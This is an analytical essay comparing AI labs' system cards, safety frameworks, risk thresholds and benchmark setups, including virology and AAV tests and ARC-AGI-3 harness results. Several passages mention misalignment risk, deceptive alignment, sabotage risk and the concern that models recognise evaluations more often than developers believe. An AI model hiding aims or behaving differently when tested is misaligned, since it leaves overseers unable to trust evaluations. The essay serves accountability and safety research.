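# Comparing AI system cards and safety reports across labs and across releases

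## What is a system card, and when are two of them comparable?

A system card is a document that an AI company publishes about a new model, usually around the day of release. It describes what the model can do, which dangers the company tested for, what it found and what safeguards are in place. Samadi (2026) points out in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* that OpenAI and Anthropic use the name "system card", while Google DeepMind often uses "model card" for much the same thing. Here, "model report" means any public document in which a developer describes a model's testing and safety.

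Readers of these documents want to know whether one company's model is more capable or more dangerous than another's, and whether capability and danger are growing from release to release. Two published scores support either comparison only if the companies obtained them in much the same way.

### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a machine learning model attach a record of one to two pages, partly so that models could be compared. The team, mostly at Google, presented the idea at a fairness conference in January 2019 and was mainly worried about bias. Researchers had found that commercial face recognition systems made far more errors on some groups, such as darker-skinned women, but only after the systems were in use. Machine learning had no equivalent of the datasheets that makers of electronic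 parts supply, which give a component's performance under different test conditions.

The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might change performance (such as a person's age or the lighting in a photograph), metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues expected that if such cards became standard, people choosing a model could compare the candidates, and practitioners could track one model's performance over time.

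One of the two worked examples in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" compares versions 1 and 5 of a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. Both versions were tested on the same set of artificial sentences with the same metric, so a reader can attribute the difference in results to the classifier. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 treated the groups more evenly. The paper also says that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and that cards are unlikely, at least in the near term, to be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading results. It recommends outside audits as well.

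The format spread so widely that researchers could gather some 32,000 cards for *What's documented in AI?* (2024). Cards close to the original purpose still appear. In November 2026 OpenAI published one, with evaluation details, for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, including Mitchell, welcomed it in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (2026) as a rare move in a field that relies on a handful of opaque tools.

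System cards were developed because a card for one model leaves out the product around it. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a prototype card for the system that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. Meta reasoned that a product combines several models with other technology, and that the same kind of image classifier may flag harmful content in one system and help choose posts in another. In 2023, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4, which Samadi treats as the central early example for general-purpose models. More than fifty experts helped test GPT-4, and OpenAI acknowledged that many of its evaluations were incomplete.

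The difference between a model and a system directly affects scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable is open to general users and has filters that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters, and Anthropic limits it to vetted users. The same model could therefore earn quite different scores on a hacking test as Fable and as Mythos. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next pair, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

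### Safety frameworks and risk reports

System cards often get mixed up with safety frameworks, which are companies' standing policies on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the company plans stronger protections, and sets out how it will make and review its decisions. Test results for a particular model belong in its system card, not in the policy, along with the company's judgement of which thresholds the model has reached.

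A periodic risk report covers several models. Under its framework, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Each report covers all models publicly available at the time, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks in certain areas. It must also explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes some overlap with system cards in threat descriptions, test results and safeguards, but finds that the reports' overall risk assessment goes further.

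The overlap can mislead someone who reads only the cards. In its September card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as "low rather than very low". The card refers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, for the explanation, which is that the company had become less certain after recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The rating went up for reasons beyond the new model's test results, but a reader comparing the two ratings could easily assume that those results explained the change.

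### How publication became a norm

Companies began to publish these documents routinely after two sets of voluntary promises. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains a pledge to publish a report for every significant new public release, covering safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Fortune (2023) reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed up. The pledge applied only to models more powerful overall than anything already released, so a company that caught up with the leaders without passing them did not have to publish a report.

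In May 2024 sixteen companies, including some from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks, and again promised to report capabilities and limitations publicly. The commitments allow them to withhold details that would increase risk, or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

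Neither text specifies tests, test conditions or a layout. The companies at the White House promised to set up or join a forum to develop shared standards, but they left the content of those standards for later. Some reports also came late. On April 9, 2025, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had still not published a report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in late March. OpenAI had published the card for Deep Research weeks after launch, and critics had faulted Meta's Llama 4 report for being too short and lacking detail.

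### What the documents look like now

In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, published in the newsletter Free Systems, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to fit model reports onto trading cards. In September 2026 they gathered 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words. That is an average of roughly 21,600 words per document, for a format that began at one or two pages. Free Systems' online index, *Model Cards*, covers 28 models from nine labs, and its entry for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lists a count of 28,000 words.

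Differences in content make cards harder to compare than differences in length do. Campsie and colleagues found that some developers fill their cards mostly with capability benchmarks, while others give more space to safety tests, the model's behaviour or the decision to release. The number of quantitative tests reported ranges from a handful to dozens. xAI published its first extensive Grok model card with Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, so readers can't compare it with an equally detailed card for an earlier Grok model.

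Readers can't count on finding everything about a model in one document. OpenAI documented GPT-5.2 in an *Update to GPT-5 System Card* and explained that its approach to safety was largely the same as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. In November 2026, Anthropic wrote part of its risk analysis for Mythos 5.2 as a change from earlier work, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists that section as an update "as a delta". This saves repetition and is reasonable when little has changed, but anyone building a table of releases has to work out which older statements still hold.

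### What can move a score besides the model

Even when two cards report the same test, their scores may differ because of the evaluation setup, which is everything besides the model that affects a score.

| Part of the setup | How it can move the score |
|---|---|
| Test version | A revised test may have fewer faulty questions or more hard ones, so the same model scores differently on it. |
| Question subset | A lab that runs only some of the questions may end up with an easier or harder set than the whole. |
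| Prompt | Clearer instructions or a few worked examples can raise the score of a model that already has the skill. |
| Tools | With web search or a way to run code, a model can find or calculate answers it would otherwise get wrong. |
| Harness (the software that runs the model through a task, also called a scaffold) | Memory and repeated steps give the model a chance to correct early mistakes. |
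| Effort | More computation spent on reasoning before the answer usually helps with hard problems. |
| Attempts | Credit for any success in several tries gives a higher figure than credit for a single try. |
| Safeguards | Filters that block dangerous requests lower the score on a test of dangerous skills, even though the underlying model is the same. |
| Grading | A stricter or more lenient grader turns the same answers into a different score. |

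A model's score can depend on how many attempts it gets at each task. Labs often report pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 0.3, that is 30% for one attempt and about 83% for five. The gain on a real test is usually smaller, because tasks vary in difficulty and a model that fails a hard one often fails it again. But if one lab reports pass@1 and another reports pass@5, the difference in attempts can still affect the scores more than the difference between the models.

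Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to draw out a model's best performance, and it involves several parts of the test setup. It matters most in tests for dangerous skills, where a low score is reassuring. A low score can mean that the model lacks the skill or that the tester made too little effort to draw it out, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

Chance affects scores even when two setups match exactly. If a model would answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, its score on a random sample of 100 has a standard error of four percentage points. The difference between two such models' scores has a standard error of almost six points, so a five-point lead could easily be luck. Mitchell and colleagues asked for confidence intervals for this kind of reason.

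### Complete, comparable, verifiable

People who complain about model reports often conflate completeness, comparability and verifiability. A report is complete if the developer states its results and how it got them. Results from different developers are comparable if the developers used the same test under the same conditions, or conditions close enough for the purpose. A claim is verifiable if an outsider can check it.

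A report can have one of these properties and lack the others. If one lab states that it ran a test at maximum effort with five attempts per task, and another states that it ran the test at default effort with one, both reports are complete on this point but the scores are not comparable. Readers can at least see from the disclosure that they shouldn't compare them. If two labs use identical setups but don't describe them, their scores are comparable but nobody outside the labs can know it. Reporting standards, which list what a report should state about each evaluation, therefore deal first with disclosure.

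To check a result on a public test, an outsider needs access to the same model as well as the exact settings. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a joint effort on this problem by the UK government's AI Security Institute and a coalition of evaluation researchers. Access can be harder to get than the settings. Anthropic tested for the risks in its framework on Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, but an outsider with an ordinary account can rerun those tests only on Fable 5.1. For some claims, the practical solution is to have a trusted third party check them. METR, an independent evaluator, tested the model's ability to automate AI research, and Anthropic says METR's findings were consistent with its own.

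Outside reviewers may be able to check claims using information that is redacted from the public document. Under its framework, Anthropic can give them a version of a risk report with few or no redactions and ask them to publish their view of its reasoning. How much this reassures a reader depends on who chose the reviewers. Anthropic chooses them, but needs the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's governing bodies.

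### Two comparisons and who needs them

Anyone who has to choose between models needs to compare different labs at the same point in time. A hospital buying an AI assistant needs to know which one makes fewer errors under the conditions in which the hospital will use it. A regulator with a small staff needs to know which developer's safeguards are weakest so it can examine those first. Labs sometimes need the comparison too. Anthropic's framework requires it to discuss how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its rivals' if it judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk and defends its own releases partly on the ground that rivals' models pose similar dangers.

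Comparing one lab's releases over time informs decisions that depend on the direction and speed of change. Legislators want to know whether dangerous capabilities are growing fast enough to justify new rules. A developer has to decide whether a new model needs stronger protection than the last one. Under the same framework, Anthropic must produce a separate risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. One of the framework's thresholds depends on whether the rate of AI progress has doubled, which nobody can judge without a consistent series of measurements.

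Comparing labs and comparing releases require different things to be held constant, and a choice that helps one comparison may harm the other. If a lab runs the same private test on every model for three years, it can track its own progress well, but outsiders can't use the results to compare it with its rivals. Suppose instead that the leading models all score near the maximum on an old test, and every lab replaces it in the same month with the same harder test, run under the same conditions. A customer choosing a model that month can then compare the options more easily, but a legislator who wants to know what has changed since last year has no baseline unless someone also runs last year's models on the new test.

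## Do the labs mean the same thing by their risk levels?

OpenAI's "High" rating for biology and Anthropic's "CB-1 capabilities" both describe a model that could help a beginner make a known weapon. Each is a capability threshold in the company's own safety framework, and the wording differs enough that the same model could meet one threshold but not the other. The labs also accept different kinds of evidence, and they have all rewritten their thresholds at least once.

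METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) surveyed twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Seven, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta but not xAI, said they intended to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. Of the five labs named here, only OpenAI still uses the framework that METR surveyed.

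### Five frameworks side by side

Anthropic last revised its policy in July 2026, and xAI (2026) issued its current framework in June. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both date from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a year older. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Lab and version | Dangers covered | Names of the levels | What reaching a level triggers |
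|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, v3.4 | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | One named threshold for each danger | Protections that Anthropic plans to apply whatever its rivals do, plus stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry |
| OpenAI, v2 | Biology and chemistry; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | High, Critical | At High, safeguards before release and security controls during development. At Critical, safeguards during development as well |
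| Google DeepMind, v3.1 | CBRN; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment (merged) | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels | Mitigation plans that Google prepares in advance |
| Meta, v2 | Chemical, biological and cyber threats in the first version; Meta describes v2 as broader | Critical is the highest | Measures that Meta lists for each level |
| xAI, June 2026 | CBRN; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | "Risk tiers", which xAI does not list | xAI goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, and may restrict features or users |

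The word "critical" appears in three of these frameworks with different meanings. OpenAI reserves it for abilities that create a kind of threat with no ready precedent. Google DeepMind uses it for any level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation, which is closer to OpenAI's High. It is therefore less alarming for a Google model to reach a "critical" level than for an OpenAI model to do so.

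Some levels have no counterpart at another lab. Anthropic reported in its September card that Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall hacking abilities of any model it had released. But Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a reader can't translate that finding into OpenAI's High or Critical levels.

OpenAI also has two frameworks. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation. The new framework includes harmful manipulation among its risks, but the Preparedness Framework no longer tracks persuasion, so whether OpenAI appears to monitor this danger depends on which document one reads. Anthropic likewise handles some legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents.

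### Whom the model helps, how much, and compared with what

All five labs cover biological weapons, so that category is a good one to compare closely. The Google DeepMind and Meta rows below use the wording of those labs' 2025 frameworks as quoted in METR's survey.

| Lab and level | Whom the model helps | How much | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help in getting and using weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated |
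| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | A well-resourced team, perhaps with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The model can replace a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise need | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | The expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can make a regulated or new one by itself | Not stated |
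| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 (2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale in reference scenarios | A world without generative AI |
| Meta, first of three outcomes (2025) | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Enough ability to succeed at complex laboratory work towards known, medium-impact weapons | Other means of reaching the same outcome, since the model must "uniquely enable" it |
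| xAI (2026) | Malicious actors | Assistance with developing, preparing or carrying out a CBRN threat | Not stated |

A model could meet one lab's threshold and not another's. Suppose a new model gives a chemistry graduate far more help than anything available in 2021, but no more than several models already on the market. It meets OpenAI's test for High, but it might not count under Meta's 2025 wording because it doesn't uniquely enable anything. If models are compared with whatever else is available, then as all models improve, each developer can argue that its own adds little. OpenAI prevents this by comparing models with what was available at a fixed date.

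The labs' thresholds may also differ in the scale of harm they cover. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, applies only to weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's definition of High refers to any known biological or chemical threat, although its framework concerns severe harm. A model that helped only with less destructive weapons might therefore be High at OpenAI and below CB-1 at Anthropic.

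Google DeepMind's test adds up harm across many possible attackers. If 1,000 people with few resources each attempt an attack, and a model raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.01 to 1. But each attacker would still have a 99.9% chance of failing, so the model probably doesn't "enable" a novice in OpenAI's sense.

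The upper levels also differ. A model that ran a laboratory and produced a known, regulated agent without human help would reach OpenAI's Critical level but not necessarily Anthropic's CB-2, which depends on whether a model can stand in for scarce experts in developing something new.

The vaguer words probably matter more in practice than these differences on paper. Two assessors could accept the same test results, use the same threshold, and still disagree about whether the help was "significant" or "meaningful".

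xAI once tried to avoid this problem with numbers. xAI (2025) published a draft in February 2025 that listed benchmarks beside placeholder limits. For a test of practical virology skills it gave 15% as an example, next to an average expert score of 22.1%. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August, and xAI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), from December, both promised quantitative thresholds. METR's survey picked out xAI and Magic, a coding company, for their emphasis on benchmark scores.

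xAI's current framework contains no numerical thresholds. It still refers to thresholds and risk tiers, but xAI writes that the final decision reflects an overall judgement of all the evidence. Outsiders have lost something they could check. A numerical limit has its own weakness, though, since a model can stay under it just by refusing to answer.

### What counts as reaching a threshold

Two labs could mean different things by "reached" even if their wording were identical. In its September card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had the CB-1 ability. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2.

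Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 had a weaker basis. The company applied its ASL-3 protections (AI Safety Level 3, a set of stronger defences against misuse and theft) as a precaution. It had not determined that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for these protections, but it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models. OpenAI did something similar for hacking in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had yet to release.

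A chart that marked both Opus 4 and Mythos 5.1 as "threshold reached" would present a suspicion and a finding as the same result. The date of a precautionary decision also depends partly on how hard the lab's tests are. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Under that rule, a lab with only easy tests would become unable to make the case sooner than a lab with hard ones, even if their models were equally capable.

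A lab can also act as though a model has crossed a threshold while maintaining that it hasn't. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research. But the company acknowledged on its update page for the policy (2026) that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which covered much of what it would have had to explain if the model had crossed the threshold.

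The most unusual case involves Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares versions of the filing. On November 2, 2026, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated AI research. On November 10, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, says that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

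Both statements can be true because either of two conditions meets Anthropic's threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The second is an observed or expected doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in substantial part to automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.

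Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a combined measure of computing power and algorithmic efficiency normally grows ninefold in a year, so two years' progress in one year would multiply it by about 81. Making every researcher twice as productive would double the input to research, but not necessarily the rate of progress.

METR's findings fit the distinction between the model and the trend. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before release and thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner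 reports that METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

The estimate is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean much. Outsiders have even less information about the basis for the November decision. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

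It still makes sense to count expectations, because the research behind faster progress is over by the time benchmark results show it, and protections introduced only then may come too late. For a reader following trends, however, forecast crossings belong in a separate column from measured ones.

### Which revisions break the series

Anthropic made its November decision under a definition that was only four months old. Ratings from before and after such a revision can't be compared. The table marks these series breaks.

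| Revision | Main change | Series break? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic v2.0, October 2024 | "ASL" comes to mean a set of safeguards and no longer a class of model; self-replication becomes a prompt for more testing; a threshold for AI research appears | Yes |
| Anthropic v2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold covers help to state weapons programmes; the AI research threshold splits in two | Yes, for AI research |
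| Anthropic v2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | For safeguards only |
| Anthropic v3.0, February 2026 | Company plans and industry recommendations replace the old required safeguards | Yes |
| Anthropic v3.1 to v3.4, April to July 2026 | New wording for AI research (twice) and for novel weapons (once) | Yes, for those two |
| OpenAI v2, April 2025 | Persuasion and the Medium level disappear; OpenAI may release High models with safeguards | Yes |
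| Google DeepMind v2.0, February 2025 | Deceptive alignment joins misuse | For the new category only |
| Google DeepMind v3.0, September 2025 | Narrower definitions of critical levels; harmful manipulation appears | Yes |
| Google DeepMind v3.1, April 2026 | Tracked levels appear; misalignment and AI research merge | Yes, for the merged category |
| Meta v2, April 2026 | "Substantially contribute" replaces "uniquely enable" | Yes |
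| xAI, June 2026 | Four risk domains replace two; numerical thresholds disappear | Yes |

Anthropic gives more detailed reasons for its changes than the other labs do. In 2024 it explained that tests fixed in advance might miss new risks, and that assessments every three months had led its teams to put frequency ahead of quality. It extended the interval to six months, which made sense for quality but left fewer results for tracking trends.

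Anthropic improved its definition of the AI research threshold, but the changes made its earlier and later judgments harder to compare. In April 2026 it specified that the threshold meant a doubling of progress in capabilities, not of researchers' productivity. In July it considered a case where progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it steady. Anthropic decided that this would not count as a doubling, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. It also admitted that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". The February verdict on Opus 4.6 and the November announcement therefore use different definitions and can't be compared directly.

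Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy changed what happens when a model crosses a risk threshold. Under earlier versions, as GovAI describes them, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without such protections. It now argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. Semafor reported the change as the end of the pledge to pause.

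Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post responding to the release, countered that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had said it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. The post accepted that readers could easily have got the impression that the policy was a binding promise. Legal freedom to revise the policy doesn't answer Mowshowitz's point about reliance, and it doesn't help anyone who took an old threshold as a forecast of what the company would do.

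OpenAI's 2025 framework revision changed its risk scale and its rule for releasing models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk". Under the new framework, it could release a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards, and would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. A Medium rating in an older card has no direct equivalent in the new system.

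OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. OpenAI removed persuasion because it thought the risk didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm, and it planned to handle it through its terms of service and monitoring. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this argument unconvincing, pointing out that the old Critical level had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their natural interest. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* viewed the new structure more favorably because it tied tests to safeguards more clearly, but criticized OpenAI for not specifying how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

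Google DeepMind's first framework (2024) covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, and its second (2025) added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that conflict with its developer's. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance. The tracked levels it added in April 2026 disrupt comparisons less, because adding a lower level needn't change the existing higher one. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomed these levels but criticised the framework for still relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

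Meta's revision seems to make its threshold easier to reach, since a model can contribute substantially to an attack without being the only thing that makes it possible. It is less clear what Meta would do if a model reached the threshold. In its earlier framework, Meta wrote that it would "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company couldn't reduce the risk. The corresponding sentence in the new framework refers only to a separate table of measures. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous".

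### Do the reports explain why the results are reassuring?

A threshold helps readers only if the lab also explains how test results led to its verdict. In June 2025 the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued that evaluation reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly didn't explain this. Models often scored well on tests of dangerous biology or hacking skills, but the companies still concluded that the abilities weren't too dangerous and seldom explained why. He also thought that weak elicitation led the companies to underestimate their models, and that they disclosed too little for outsiders to tell by how much.

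A model can score well and still be safe. It may answer written questions about virology as well as an expert but be no use to someone who lacks basic lab skills. But the lab has to make that argument, ideally by giving evidence about the missing skill and saying what result would have changed its mind. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the lab had good reasons for its judgement or just chose the convenient one.

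Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a marked improvement on one topic, misalignment. It sets out its case as eight numbered claims, two of them with sub-claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and another is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report then lists ways the case could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A critic can attack a particular claim and see how much of the conclusion depends on it.

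METR's review of the same report is useful because it separates the level of risk from the threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic on the level of risk but was less sure about the threshold. However, METR had access to a private version of the report and other confidential data, so ordinary readers have to take part of the argument on trust.

For biology, the 2025 criticism now applies only in part. Anthropic accepts that its leading models have CB-1 abilities, so it no longer has to explain why high scores on those tests imply a lack of skill. It has to show that its filters and access controls stop people from misusing those abilities. The criticism still applies to CB-2, where Anthropic relies on its models falling short of the threshold. Similarly, when OpenAI can't rule out a Critical ability, it has to show that its safeguards are adequate, and the lack of a stated level of assurance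 matters most there. xAI is the hardest to assess, because a reader who doesn't know its tiers can't judge whether a result should have put a model in a higher one.

### Should the thresholds be the same?

Labs have some good reasons to keep their own thresholds. The science is young, and Anthropic writes that it can't yet give highly specific detail in advance about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. METR's survey quotes Microsoft defending descriptive thresholds as more flexible across models and contexts. Products also differ. A company that lets anyone download a model can't add filters to those copies later, so it may want to act at a lower level of ability. Finally, if every lab adopted the same flawed threshold, they could all miss the same danger.

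Most of these arguments support different tests and responses better than they support different definitions of the ability. Whether a biology graduate could build a weapon with a model's help doesn't depend on which company trained the model. Labs could agree on the person, the task and the baseline, and each still decide when to act and what to do.

Anthropic warns that, with so much left to each developer, one company's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and it would prefer third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. The question also matters in law, because legislation increasingly uses the frameworks as a reference. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Outsiders can evidently apply the same criteria to different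 companies' policies, but the results don't tell them whether two companies' models have the same dangerous ability.

The labs' own promises about competitors make the strongest case for common definitions. Anthropic promises to delay development if three conditions all hold: it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model; there is clear evidence that no rival will soon match it; and it can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It defines "highly capable" by its own threshold for automated AI research, which no other lab uses. OpenAI's provision for releasing a critical-risk model also depends on whether a rival's model is similar. Each company would have to judge the other's model against a threshold the other has never tested for, while it has a commercial interest in the answer.

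## Can scores on the same test be compared across labs?

Differences between two labs' evaluation setups can change a benchmark score by more than the gap between their models. This can make scores hard to compare across labs, even though they are numbers from named tests and look easier to compare than risk levels.

### Answer formats and refusals

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, created the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on the test, the same as the older o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three labs' reports against a reporting checklist in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* and found that the two models' equal scores depended on the answer format. OpenAI had used a version with one correct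 option per question. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Someone who read only OpenAI's report could have concluded that its models had stopped improving at virology. Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may already have been near the practical ceiling of the easier version. Guessing also helps more on that version, where a blind guess among four options is right one time in four. On the harder version, which has four statements that could each be true or false, a blind guess is right one time in sixteen. OpenAI did disclose the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the report came out.

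The format also affects comparisons with people. SecureBio's 36 virology experts averaged 22.1% on the harder version, so the fair comparison is with o3's 44%.

OpenAI has since adopted the harder format, but refusals now complicate the comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 55.8% on 322 questions, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct. SecureBio tested a pre-release version and got 57.8%, leaving out the questions the model refused. Anthropic reported 58% for Mythos 5.1. Astra is therefore either two points behind Mythos 5.1 or five points ahead, depending on whether about 24 refused questions count as correct.

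OpenAI counts refusals as successes because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer, and an overestimate is the safer mistake in a test for dangerous knowledge. On a 60-question test of practical know-how that rarely appears in print, Astra answered 38 questions correctly (63%) and refused 16. Counting the refusals as successes raises its score to 90%, which is above OpenAI's warning line of 80%. OpenAI cautions that some of the large jumps in its adjusted scores come mostly from safety training, which made Astra refuse more often than earlier models.

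### One name for two tasks

Labs sometimes use one name for tests that differ much more than this. Both OpenAI and Anthropic report on "AAV capsid packaging prediction", which each ran with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. AAVs are harmless viruses that carry genes into cells for gene therapy. The model has to predict which altered versions of the virus's outer shell will assemble properly. Predicting this well is an early sign of skill at designing viruses.

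| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Help for the model | 5,000 labelled examples and web search | No labelled examples or internet in the condition that decides the result |
| Task | Predict how well 1,100 other versions will assemble | Give the probability that each of 1,000 versions will assemble |
| Measure | Rank correlation: 1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for no relation | AUROC, the chance of rating a working shell above a failed one: 0.5 for guessing |
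| Warning line | 0.600, based on expert advice | The score of ESM-2, an openly available protein model, applied in a simple way |
| Result | Astra scored 0.528, below the line | Mythos 5.1 scored above the line |

A summary that listed Anthropic's model as above the line and OpenAI's as below it would be accurate but would probably mislead readers. OpenAI notes that a simple use of ESM-2 scores 0.288 on its version of the test. Astra would easily pass a line set Anthropic's way, although it had labelled examples to learn from.

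### The harness can matter more than the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation that created it, tested Astra with two harnesses and published both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

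| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
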